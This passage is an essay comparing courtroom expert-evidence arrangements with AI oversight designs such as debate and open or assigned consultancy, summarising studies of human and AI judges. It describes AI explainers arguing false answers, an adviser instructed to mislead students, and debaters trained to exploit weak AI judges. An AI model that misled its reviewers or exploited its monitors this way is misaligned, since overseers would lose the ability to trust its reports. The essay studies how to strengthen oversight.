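Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, tried to measure accuracy directly. Wong, Aharoni and colleagues (2015), in *The Potential of Blind Collaborative Justice*, described a theft in a building where 10% of the people had used a stairwell. Software correctly identified 99% of the people who had used it, but also wrongly identified 11% of those who had not. It identified the defendant as having used the stairwell. The question was how likely it was that he really had:

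probability = (0.10 × 0.99) / (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.11) = 50%

The 580 respondents, recruited through scientific societies, imagined working for the prosecution, for the defence, or for a client whose identity they did not know. Some learned in advance that a panel of 12 scientists had unanimously answered 50%. The others answered first, then heard the panel's answer and could change their own.

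Before hearing from the panel, 88% of respondents were wrong. People who had served as expert witnesses did worse than those who had not. Among respondents who answered before seeing the panel's view and could then change their answer, the average error fell from 34 percentage points to 28. Knowing the panel's answer in advance also seemed to help, by 3.5 points. When the researchers removed 98 people who had answered 10% and appeared to have misunderstood the question, this advantage disappeared, but the improvement among those who could change their answer remained.

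This result is disappointing because the panel had given the respondents the right answer. Their average error of 28 points means that many of them ignored it. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that those who did change their answers may have deferred to the panel without seeing why it was right.

The panel did much better. Ten of its 12 members were right at the start, and the other two corrected themselves in the next round, after the organisers circulated everyone's anonymous arguments. But all 12 had doctorates in fields that use this kind of reasoning. A panel of 12 drawn at random from the respondents would have included only one or two people with the right answer, and might have agreed on a wrong one.

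Blinding had no clear benefit. Blinded respondents were about as accurate as those working for the defence and slightly more accurate than those working for the prosecution, though that difference could easily be due to chance. However, the researchers measured how far each answer was from 50%, but not in which direction. A prosecution expert who said 80% and a defence expert who said 20% would have had the same error, so the measure could miss the partisanship that blinding should prevent. The respondents also had no real client and were solving a maths problem, which leaves little room for judgement. I think the study is weak evidence against blinding.

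### Kantrowitz's Science Court

Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, wanted to replace the lay judge on questions of scientific fact. In a 1967 article in *Science*, he proposed an institution for scientific judgement. In 1976 a presidential task force he chaired published a more detailed plan for what became known as the Science Court.

The court would deal with scientific disputes behind government decisions, such as whether to allow a food additive. A scientist would act as advocate for each side, setting out factual claims and the evidence for them. The opposing advocate would accept or challenge each claim. The two would then argue the challenged claims, with cross-examination, before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields who had no stake in the result. The panel would publish its conclusions on the facts and could point out where new research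 was needed, but it would not say whether the government should allow the additive.

This is close to the expert tribunal that Learned Hand wanted in 1901, but it keeps the opposing advocates. Judges from neighbouring fields could recognise a missing control group and would be less committed to the disputed field's assumptions than its members are.

Some scientists and officials supported the plan, but the federal government never ran the proposed trial. Critics doubted that anyone could separate the facts from the politics, since whoever chooses the factual questions can influence the decision. They also feared that a panel's ruling would carry more authority than the evidence deserved and could make a scientific question look settled too early. In 1977, Governor Rudy Perpich of Minnesota proposed a science court to examine the health effects of a high-voltage power line that farmers were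 fighting, but the two sides could not agree on the terms. The farmers also questioned whether the line was needed at all, which a ruling on the facts would not have settled.

The critics were right that a panel of scientists can't decide how much risk is acceptable. But whether an additive causes tumours in rats at a given dose is a factual question, and officials making the political decision would be better off knowing the answer.

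### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who selects the expert | Who pays | Who challenges the expert | What the lay judge sees | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing hired experts | Each party | Each party | The opposing lawyer and expert | Two opinions, often days or weeks apart | Selection and allegiance exaggerate the disagreement |
| Court-appointed expert | The judge, often through personal contacts | Usually the parties, in shares the judge sets | Both parties, often gently | A neutral opinion, sometimes alongside hired ones | Mistakes may go unexamined, especially if the whole field shares them |
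| Single joint expert | The parties together, or the court if they disagree | The parties | Both parties, mostly through written questions | One report | The report can hide disagreement within the field |
| Concurrent evidence | Each party | Each party | The opposing expert, the judge and the lawyers | A joint statement, then both experts answering the same questions | Allegiance can persist, and a forceful expert can dominate |
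| Blinded expert | An intermediary, at random | The party, through the intermediary | The opposing lawyer and expert | An opinion formed without knowing the client | The party can discard unfavourable opinions |
| Science Court (proposed) | Each side chooses an advocate, and the organisers choose neutral scientists as judges | The sponsoring agency | The opposing advocate | The panel's published findings of fact | The sides may not agree on which questions are factual |

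A court could combine some of these arrangements. Each side could commission a single blinded expert, and the two experts could then write a joint statement and testify together. Neither would have a client to please while forming an opinion, and the judge would still hear them question each other. None of the experiments described here tried this combination. The two experts might agree, because an intermediary that picks experts at random does not try to find one who supports each side. Their agreement would be useful information if the field is united, but the judge would then have nobody with a motive to look for a mistake they share.

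## Whether the verdict is still the lay judge's own

When two experts agree, a judge who cannot follow their reasoning may adopt their answer, which legal scholars call deference. The alternative is education, in which the experts teach her enough to reach her own conclusion. Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller drew this distinction in *The Common Law Theory of Experts* (1993) and argued that experts should teach the jury rather than dictate to it.

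American jury instructions mostly reflect the same view. *The Consensus Rule* (Cheng, 2022) quotes Oklahoma's, under which jurors need not "surrender" their own judgment to a witness because of the witness's education, training or experience. There are exceptions, such as medical malpractice cases, where jurors are supposed to defer to doctors on what counts as proper care.

### Experts as teachers

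Allen (1994), in *Expertise and the Daubert Decision*, accepted that jurors might need months of instruction before they could decide some scientific cases intelligently. But jurors also need that much instruction in many cases without any science, such as a conspiracy involving dozens of people over several years. Allen asked why courts should treat science differently, since in these other cases they don't let jurors defer to an outsider, and the parties have to explain the evidence in terms the jurors can understand.

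Cheng concedes that reading research takes less expertise than producing it, but he replies that a few hours of trial testimony still aren't enough to acquire it. Judges who learn a little science also tend to turn it into rules that scientists would reject. Some treat a p-value of 0.05 as the line between good and bad evidence. Others assess each study separately and won't let an expert weigh the research as a whole.

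That is a serious problem when the answer depends on a field's accumulated judgement, but less serious when the dispute is about one identifiable flaw, because a clear demonstration of the flaws helped jurors recognise a bad study. For example, a reviewer can learn in ten minutes why a sycophancy benchmark needs to include some users who are right.

Even then, she may take the AI explainer's word that this benchmark includes such users. Cheng acknowledges that students always take some things on their teacher's word, so education and deference may differ only in degree. For any decision, it is more useful to ask which points the lay judge took on trust and which she worked out herself.

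### Choosing by credentials

Brewer (1998), in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process*, imagines two groups of mathematicians who disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Each group has heard the other's reasons and remains unconvinced. Someone proposes that a dozen non-mathematicians listen to both groups and decide who is right. Brewer argues that nobody who cared about the truth would choose this method, yet courts use a disturbingly similar one.

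Brewer argues that people need to understand the aims and methods of science to choose between competing scientists for a good reason. Most judges and jurors don't, so they rely on credentials, reputation and demeanour. Brewer calls such choices "epistemically arbitrary", meaning that the judge or juror has no adequate reason to think the chosen expert is right. A verdict that depends on such a choice is often legally unjustified too. Litigants are entitled to due process, or fair procedure, and he thinks this should include a decision that isn't arbitrary in this sense, a requirement he calls intellectual due process.

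One objection is that a cue can help even someone who doesn't understand the science. If the expert with the better research record is right in 65% of disagreements between two experts, a juror who always picks that expert will do much better than one who tosses a coin. *No Need to Toss a Coin* accepts Brewer's principle but examines several philosophers' attempts to solve the problem of conflicting experts.

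The objection works only if the cue is still informative after the lawyers have chosen their experts. If both sides hire distinguished professors, credentials no longer help the juror choose between them, and lawyers also select experts for a confident manner. The juror would also need some reason to believe the 65% figure, and courts don't record how often experts turn out to be right. Brewer's argument is therefore strong against relying on demeanour, but weaker against relying on a record of past predictions that somebody has checked.

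A judge can also give written reasons and still fail Brewer's test. Erica Beecher-Monas, a law professor, argues that many federal judges avoid the science when deciding what evidence to admit, and instead apply convenient rules with little scientific basis. As a result, they exclude uncontroversial evidence and admit baseless evidence. In her view, this too deprives the parties of intellectual due process.

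### Asking what the field believes

Cheng accepts that laypeople can't judge the science, so he would have jurors decide what scientists believe rather than who is right. In a case about a drug, they would decide whether the scientific community believes it causes a disease, and if so, they would have to accept that it does. The parties would still call their own experts, but as evidence of what the field thinks, and there would be no more Daubert hearings.

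Judges apply the *Frye* test before the jury hears the evidence, but under Cheng's rule the jury identifies the consensus and must then follow it. Jurors would still make the value judgements, such as whether a company that knew of a risk acted negligently. If the field is divided into schools, Cheng thinks the jury should adopt one school's view instead of inventing its own. Jurors would decide the scientific question themselves only if the field has not developed a view.

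A consensus can be wrong. For years doctors dismissed Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's claim that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, and they later won a Nobel Prize for that discovery. Cheng replies that such cases are famous because they are rare, and that a jury has little chance of picking out the rare dissenter who will turn out to be right. His answer is convincing as far as accuracy is concerned.

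The legal scholar Tony Ward objects on different grounds. In *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority* (2016), he argues that only a weak form of deference is appropriate in court. In a passage Cheng quotes, Ward writes that those who decide a case must be able to justify the decision from their own understanding of the evidence, so accuracy alone isn't enough. Cheng answers that it is odd to demand reasons from juries, which normally give none, and that accuracy is the best a layperson can achieve. The point about juries is fair, but it doesn't apply to a judge sitting alone, who has to explain her decision. Allen (2015), in *A Note To My Philosophical Friends About Expertise And Legal Systems*, adds that evidence law serves purposes other than finding the truth, including good government and the orderly running of trials.

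The most damaging reply challenges the claim that any layperson can identify a consensus. In *The Consensus Rule*, a response that shares Cheng's main title, Evans (2022) points out that whether experts agree depends on how one words the question. Scientists who agree that a chemical and a disease are correlated may disagree about whether the chemical causes the disease. Different disciplines may also reach conflicting consensuses. Jurors would then have to decide which experts to trust about what the consensus is, using the same everyday cues as before.

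A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the consensus is right with probability q, and jurors identify it correctly with probability r. If they adopt the opposite answer whenever they misidentify it, and those mistakes are unrelated to whether the consensus is right, then

jury's accuracy = rq + (1 − r)(1 − q)

If the scientific consensus is right 95% of the time and jurors identify it correctly 80% of the time, jurors who follow Cheng's rule are right 77% of the time. If they identify it correctly only 60% of the time, this falls to 59%. Jurors who would have been right 65% of the time by judging the science themselves gain from the rule only if they can identify the consensus more than two thirds of the time.

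Evans would keep the deference but have a judge identify the consensus at a hearing before trial. If the consensus were strong, the jury would have to accept it, and neither side could call witnesses against it. If it were partial, the judge would describe the disagreement to the jury, such as the one between fingerprint examiners, who vouch for their method, and academic critics, who say nobody has shown it to be reliable. *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise* (Caudill, Collins and Evans, 2024) develops the idea. Judges who run many such hearings gain experience that jurors lack, but they are still outsiders to the field.

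The field cannot have a consensus on the new method in the sycophancy claim, but it may have one on how to test such methods. The reviewer could defer to the field on whether a benchmark needs cases where the user is right, then check for herself whether this benchmark has any.

### How courts distinguish help from surrender

Many American courts used to forbid witnesses from giving an opinion on the "ultimate issue", the question the jury had to answer, reasoning that this would take over the jury's role. Under a strict version of the ban, a doctor could testify that a spermicide was capable of causing a birth defect but not that it had caused a particular child's. The ban was hard to apply and encouraged evasive wording. The argument for it was also weak, since jurors are free to reject an opinion they hear.

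Federal courts dropped the general ban in 1975, when Rule 704 provided that an opinion is not objectionable just because it addresses an ultimate issue. The drafters noted that judges could still exclude opinions that merely tell the jury what result to reach. In a dispute over a will, for example, a witness should not simply say whether the dead man had the legal capacity to make one. The witness may give jurors something to reason with by saying whether the man understood what he owned and who his natural heirs were.

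Congress restored part of the ban in 1984, after a jury found John Hinckley, who had shot President Reagan, not guilty by reason of insanity. Since then, an expert in a criminal case may not say whether the defendant had the mental state that the crime or defence requires. *Diaz v. United States* (2024) shows how little such a ban can achieve. Delilah Diaz said she didn't know there were drugs in the car she was driving, and a government agent testified that most couriers do know. The Supreme Court allowed this because he had not said that Diaz herself knew. That question was formally left to the jurors, but to conclude that she knew, they only had to infer that she was like most couriers.

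Other limits apply to people who help the judge directly. In *Reilly v. United States* (1988), a case about a child injured at birth, the trial judge consulted an economist about damages. The appeal court held that a judge may use a technical adviser, but only rarely, when the issues are unusually difficult. The adviser can explain terms and theories and act as a sounding board, but may not supply evidence or decide the case. The court recommended naming the adviser to the parties before the appointment, putting the adviser's task in writing, and having the adviser swear afterwards that they kept to it.

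A special master, whom a judge appoints to hear evidence and report findings, can take over more of the judge's work. In *La Buy v. Howes Leather* (1957), a judge with a crowded calendar sent two complicated antitrust cases to a master for trial. Under the rules at the time, he would have had to accept the master's findings of fact unless they were clearly wrong. The Supreme Court called this "little less than an abdication of the judicial function". It said the cases' complexity did not justify the referral, because difficult cases have a greater need for an experienced judge. But it suggested that a master might calculate each plaintiff's damages after the judge had decided who was liable. Federal judges must now make their own decision on any objection to a master's factual findings, unless the parties agree otherwise.

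Some judges have divided the work similarly with court-appointed experts. Cecil and Willging describe commercial cases in which the judge asked an accountant to explain the accepted methods for valuing a disputed claim, rather than to value it. The judge still has a decision to make, though she may need the accountant to do the arithmetic.

Jurors may accept a court-appointed expert's opinion simply because the expert is neutral. In *Kian v. Mirro Aluminum* (1980), a federal court in Michigan feared that a court-sponsored expert could turn trial by jury into "trial by witness". The near-perfect agreement between courts and their appointed experts is consistent with that fear, but good explanations by the experts could also produce it.

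German courts, which rely heavily on experts they appoint, address the problem by requiring judges to give written reasons. A civil judge must assess the expert's report critically and state the grounds for the decision. If a party's own expert contradicts the report, the judge can't prefer the court's expert without dealing with the contradiction, for example by questioning that expert further or ordering another report. If she departs from the view of the court's expert, she must show where she got the knowledge to do so.

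In German criminal cases, a judge who follows an expert must normally set out the opinion's factual basis and main steps so that an appeal court can check them. For a standardised procedure, such as a routine blood-alcohol test, the result is usually enough. This is a sensible use of effort because it lets judges defer on routine points but requires them to explain the opinion where the expert used judgement. A judge can still paraphrase a report she doesn't understand, though gaps in the paraphrase may reveal that.

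### What the reviewer's file should show

Suppose the reviewer approves the sycophancy claim after reading an AI explainer's account of it. Her file contains one note: "The gains are robust, the monitors found no violations, and the method removes sycophancy." She could have written this without understanding the research, or the explainer could have written it for her, so the note proves only that she signed it.

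Now suppose the file shows that the judge asked, before opening the explanation, whether the trained model still agrees with users who are right. She then lists what she took on trust, including the scores, which came from a separate evaluator. She notes that every user in the original benchmark was mistaken, so it could not answer her question. Although the explainer had called the benchmark adequate, she ordered a new test in which half the users were right. The trained model agreed with those users as often as it had before training, and it gave in to mistaken users less often. She therefore accepts that the method reduces sycophancy on these tests, but rejects the claim that the method removes it.

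This file would satisfy most of the courts' tests. She set the explainer's task, as *Reilly* recommends for advisers. Like a German judge, she recorded the facts she started from and how she resolved a contradiction. She also decided the question afresh. A reviewer who approves everything except the obvious mistakes she notices is closer to the judge in *La Buy*, who would have had to accept any finding that wasn't clearly wrong.

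She can agree with the explainer and still have decided for herself. If the new test had supported "removes", she could have approved the claim as written, and the file would have been equally good evidence that the decision was hers. But she must have been able to refuse. If her employer gives her four minutes per claim and no way to order a test, even a detailed note shows little more than that she signed off.

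An AI system could also produce the detailed file. American courts face a similar problem when a judge asks the winning side's lawyers to draft the findings. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the Supreme Court criticised judges who copy such drafts word for word, but it treated the findings in that case as the judge's own. He had first sent the lawyers a memorandum with his decision and main reasons. He then let the losing side object to the draft, and the version he issued differed from it.

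A reviewer can use the same sequence by writing down her provisional decision and reasons before letting the explainer draft the full approval. Someone else should keep the dated versions, since a file that she or the explainer can rewrite afterwards won't show who decided first. A complete file gives the next reviewer specific facts and steps to check, but it doesn't prove that the decision was right, because a misleading explanation can lead a careful person to a well-reasoned mistake.

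## Experiments with opposing and single AI explainers

Researchers can measure how well an AI explainer helps a lay judge if they already know the right answer. In most of these experiments, the judge is a person or a weaker language model that chooses between a right and a wrong answer after hearing from one or two AI systems. The designs differ in who decides which answer an AI system argues for, and in whether a second system argues for the other answer.

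### The designs and their courtroom counterparts

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. They resemble experts hired by opposing sides, except that the experimenter assigns their positions, whereas a lawyer might consult ten experts and hire the one whose opinion helps most. Both systems are usually copies of the same model, so neither side has a more capable expert.

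In assigned consultancy, one AI system argues for an answer it was given, right or wrong, and the judge may question it. This is like a trial in which only one side has hired an expert. In the experiments, the AI system is assigned the correct answer half the time.

Open consultancy is the same, except that the AI system chooses which answer to argue for. It has no client, so it comes closest to a court-appointed expert. The match is loose, because a good neutral expert would also admit doubts and say where the field disagrees. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to Roger (2024), who also proposes training the AI system on how far it convinces its evaluator. That training would make it more like an expert who forms her own opinion but is paid for persuading the judge.

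### Why beating an assigned consultant proves little about neutral experts

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed assigned consultancy as a worst case. Developers commonly train language models on human ratings of the models' answers. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, this training rewards answers that merely sound true. The assigned consultant imitates a model that has learned to give such answers, and argues for the wrong answer half the time.

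Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the right answers a consultant argues for and rejects 40% of the wrong ones. If the consultant is right in a share q of cases, then

judge's accuracy = 0.9q + 0.4(1 − q)

With an assigned consultant, q is one half and the judge is right 65% of the time. A debate that raised her accuracy to 75% would do better than the assigned consultant, but worse than an open consultant that is right 84% of the time, which would raise her accuracy to 82%. In this example, an open consultant does better than the debate whenever it is right more than 70% of the time.

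In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the right answer 84% of the time on text questions that came without a source article. Kenton and colleagues say that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

Open consultancy has the opposite problem. A judge who believed everything the consultant said would be right 84% of the time, slightly more often than the judge in the example, who tried to evaluate the consultant's claims. A judge can therefore be highly accurate just by deferring. A reviewer's job is to catch the explainer's mistakes, so a useful experiment also measures how well she does when the explainer is wrong.

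### Earlier experiments, from 2023 and 2024

Michael and colleagues asked judges hard questions about science fiction stories that the judges had not read. The debaters had the story and could quote short passages from it, which the software marked as genuine. Twelve of the 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, came from New York University's debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between people and 74% after questioning a single human consultant. The debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy.

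The ten-point difference is based on few people, and the comparison was not fully controlled because the researchers added consultancy months after the debates had started. The verified quotations also helped, since debaters could leave out awkward passages but could not invent convenient ones. Milgrom and Roberts made the same assumption about evidence.

In 46% of the wrong decisions after a debate, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the wrong decisions after a consultancy, the consultant had obscured the evidence. Debates should therefore become more reliable as debaters become more skilled, whereas more skilled consultants should be more likely to mislead.

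Khan and colleagues (2024) found signs of both in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which used the same kind of reading task with language models doing the arguing. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Recchia and colleagues report that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

Kenton and colleagues replaced the human judges with language models and covered nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat assigned consultancy on all of them. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when only the debaters could read the source article. Without that information advantage, debate helped little or not at all.

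They also tested open consultancy and open debate, in which one AI system chose its answer and another argued against it. The court equivalent of an open debate is a hired critic opposing a neutral expert. When the open consultant was wrong, the judges usually believed it anyway. They were much better at noticing the mistake in an open debate, but did somewhat worse when the first system was right. Because the first system was usually right, adding an opponent did not raise overall accuracy, and in some cases lowered it.

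This is the most direct comparison of the two arrangements, but it used no human judges. Kenton and colleagues also partly reconstructed the open consultant by taking consultants that had been told what to argue and keeping the cases where the instruction matched the model's own answer. None of these consultants had the option to express uncertainty.

### The 2026 experiment with human judges

The best current evidence on people comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical subjects such as nuclear fusion and exoplanets. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

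One pair concerned whether the American government in the 1970s had banned supersonic passenger flights or had supported exploratory research and then given up. The first debater pointed out that Concorde was carrying passengers by 1976. The second replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

The researchers recruited participants online and first asked them which of two general statements about the subject they believed. This let the researchers balance people who started with the right general view against people who started with the wrong one. The participants then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence. Each participant then read a single debate or questioned a single consultant, and chose again.

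The five experiments included 507 people, but the main comparison includes 172 of them. The numbers of people who switched are calculated from the percentages that Carro and colleagues report.

| | Debate | Assigned consultant |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
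| Average confidence before | 58 | 57 |
| Average confidence after | 68 | 73 |

People who questioned a consultant abandoned right answers about as readily as wrong ones, as one would expect if they followed whichever answer the consultant argued for. They also became much more confident. People who read a debate mostly kept their right answers and gave up about a third of their wrong ones.

The improvement with debate was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). It was about 19 points larger than the change with a consultant (rough 95% interval, 2 to 36 points). So debate probably did better, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain. The debate group also happened to start ten points lower, which left it more room to improve.

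Even after the debate, 39 of the 92 people chose the false statement. The 95% interval for their final accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%, so this group alone doesn't show that people who read a debate do better than a coin toss. Two other groups also read debates before discussing them. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, but neither rise was significant. When all three groups are pooled, accuracy rises from about 48% to 59%. The final accuracy is clearly better than chance, but the gain is smaller than the headline figure.

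Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions. They gave 89 people a debate on one question and then tested them on another about the same subject. Accuracy was 58%, with an interval from 49% to 67%, which weakly supports this.

Discussing a debate they had all read made people more confident but not more accurate. In the mock trial about mitochondrial DNA, though, deliberation improved jurors' understanding. In the debate study, combining people's separate answers worked better than discussion. When the researchers sorted people into groups of three and weighted each vote by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. They formed these groups afterwards from people already in the study, so this isn't independent evidence. Still, it suggests asking several reviewers to decide separately before they talk.

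The task was in some ways easier than reviewing research, because the false side often had to defend something absurd, such as the claim that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. But the debaters could also invent facts, which made it harder, since nothing checked their statements the way the software had checked quotations from the stories. No subject specialist checked the answer key. It counts as true one general statement, that 3D printing has enabled "the artificial fabrication of human organs", which is true only on a generous reading.

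### Why AI judges gained less

If debate worked as well with AI judges, a developer could check thousands of claims without human judges. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several language models. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a change that could be due to chance.

The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so a debate could teach them little and might talk them out of a right answer. The researchers therefore also told the models to start from a true or false general belief. Debate then moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had been given. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly, but only to about 60%. The instructions told each judge to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change its mind if the argument was good enough,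 and some of the results may reflect how a model handled that conflict.

When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. A copy in the minority usually switched to the majority's answer, whether or not that answer was right. Discussion did raise accuracy, from 58% to 64%, on panels of seven judges drawn from a pool of five models. Those judges also had different demographic personas, so it is unclear which kind of diversity helped. Either way, agreement among several copies of one AI monitor is little better evidence than one copy's opinion.

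### Judges who already have a view

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) studied people with stronger opinions, comparing judges with mainstream beliefs to sceptical judges on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Carro and colleagues, who modelled their own grouping on this study, report that Rahman's human judges gained less from debate than theirs but started from a higher level. Many people already know the arguments about COVID-19, so six short speeches may add less.

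A reviewer of AI research may have no opinion about the method but strongly believe that the AI explainer is usually right. Recchia and colleagues tested people in this position. Their first study gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the AI system was usually, but not always, right. It was right on three of each person's four questions. Everyone could question it freely, and half first read AI-written arguments for both answers.

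Participants were right 55% of the time on their own. After consulting the AI system they were right 71% of the time, but they would have reached 75% by accepting its original answers. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments did help when the AI system's original answer was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis. Kenton and colleagues had found much the same with AI judges.

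In 72 cases, a participant was right even though the AI system's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the system gave the participant the right answer this time. In 40, the participant noticed that the system contradicted itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or both. Asking the same question in several ways is therefore useful, but it won't expose an explainer that is consistently wrong.

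The second study gave people more time and outside sources. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. All first saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and its argument for that answer. Half also received a list of points to research that GPT-4 had written. The list made no detectable difference, with the two groups scoring 73% and 74%. Specialists thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to help.

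Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. They seem to have treated support for any part of the argument as support for its conclusion. Ten other people worked without AI help and also averaged 73%. Two of them did better than all 106 others. Ten people are too few to prove the explainer was useless, but the result is a good reason for a reviewer to look at the evidence before reading the explanation.

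### Advisers that are always wrong

Reviewers might hope to learn from experience which explainers to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with psychology students in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Each student answered 30 questions on physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which argued for whatever answer the experimenters assigned. It was right in all of the first four conversations for some students and wrong in all four for others. The experimenters used the fifth conversation to measure how much the students still trusted it.

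| Experiment | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Persuaded by an adviser that had always been right | Persuaded by an adviser that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second (128 students) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third (420 students) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third (420 students) | No | 38% | 48% |

Students learned to distrust a bad adviser when somebody told them the right answers, but without that feedback the adviser's record made no detectable difference. In the third experiment's last row, the adviser that had always been wrong was more persuasive than the other, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35).

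The first two experiments ended with a question on which the student had little confidence. The third ended with one that the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The adviser still changed the minds of more than a third of the students who received no feedback. Across the third experiment, 42% of students were persuaded by a conversation, compared with 17% by a bare message naming the supposed right answer. Each percentage in the table's last two rows is fairly uncertain because the third experiment split its students into eight groups of 39 to 61, some of which saw only the bare message.

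Knowledge gave students some protection. The first conversation was always about a question they felt sure of, and the adviser persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was arguing for the truth and 57% when it was not. On questions they were unsure about, there was no detectable difference. A reviewer outside her field will mostly face questions she is unsure about.

Even students who noticed that the adviser was often wrong rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations, although the experimenters had told the adviser to mislead them. Jones and colleagues did not test an opposing adviser, so the study doesn't show whether one could have replaced the missing feedback.

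### The comparison that is still missing

None of these experiments compared the decisions of people given a neutral explainer with those of people given an opposing pair. Carro and colleagues assigned the consultant a side, so it was not neutral. Kenton and colleagues compared these two arrangements, but with AI judges. Recchia and colleagues came closest, but the people who read opposing arguments also questioned the AI system. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no public test in which any method of this kind had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model.

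The questions are also unlike those in real research. Each has a known answer and only two options, and most of the texts take a few minutes to read. In the sycophancy case, the right answer was that the method reduces sycophancy but doesn't remove it. If one debater had been required to argue that the method removes sycophancy and the other that it does nothing, neither would have argued for the right answer, but a neutral explainer could have proposed it. The two papers that Kirgis and colleagues had graded were real research, but specialists graded them, and the study didn't compare ways of explaining the work to non-specialists.

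The AI systems in these studies also had not learned to win. The experimenters only instructed them to argue, and companies had already trained most of them to be honest. Carro and colleagues describe more recent work in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge raised accuracy in mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

A better experiment would use claims from finished research that independent teams had already tried to reproduce. Some reviewers would receive an explainer that could choose its own conclusion and state its doubts, some an opposing pair, and some only the paper and the data. The researchers would report reviewers' accuracy separately for the claims the explainer got wrong. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 65% and 75% overall accuracy, the experiment would need about 330 independent decisions per group, compared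 with the 92 and 80 that Carro and colleagues had. If the explainer were wrong on a quarter of the claims, detecting a difference between 40% and 50% accuracy on those claims would take about 1,500 decisions per group across all claims.

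## Which courtroom conditions hold for AI explainers

The experiments do not show whether a reviewer does better with one neutral explainer or with two opposing ones. Until somebody runs that comparison, she can ask whether the conditions that make each arrangement work in court also hold for AI systems. For example, she can rerun a researcher's code, while a judge has no equivalent way to check a doctor's memory of an examination. However, the threat of losing a professional licence can deter a doctor from misleading a court, and it cannot deter an AI system.

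### Opposed interests and shared blind spots

Competition between experts works best when the two sides want opposite decisions. A developer can arrange this by training or instructing two copies of a model so that one gains whatever the other loses, but keeping them opposed takes more effort. Carro and colleagues ran an experiment with human judges in which both debaters were copies of one model. They required each debater to follow a consistent line of argument because they feared that models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position and express it in different words.

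Shared knowledge is a bigger problem. Two copies of a model learned from the same data, so a flaw that one misses may well escape the other. Suppose the model misses a certain kind of flaw with probability m, and r is the correlation between the two copies' misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). The critic matters most when the researcher has missed something, and in those cases

P(critic misses it too) = m + r(1 − m)

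If m is 20%, an independent critic would miss 20% of the researcher's errors, while a critic with r at 0.75 would miss 80%.

These numbers are invented, but a reviewer could estimate r by planting known errors in finished papers and recording which ones each copy misses. r may be lower than she fears, since a copy told to look for faults has a different task from the copy that wrote the paper. In the NeurIPS experiment, the agents' own AI reviewer found many of the most damaging flaws. Still, Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Elasky and others that, when debaters have no private information, debate helps only if they are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Two debaters with the same blind spot lack that advantage on the errors they both miss, which is where the reviewer needs it.

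Opposing experts in court can also share a mistake, as when two forensic dentists both believe in bite-mark comparison. A litigant can look for a critic outside the profession. Similarly, a reviewer can use another developer's model, which will probably share fewer of the researcher's mistakes, though developers train on much of the same public text.

### What could replace perjury

An expert who lies in court risks prosecution, and a careless one may lose work. An AI explainer has nothing comparable at stake in the case before the reviewer. The developer can instead penalize it during training by lowering its reward whenever a check exposes a false statement. The developer can make this penalty as large as necessary, so in theory lying would lower the expected reward even if checks were rare.

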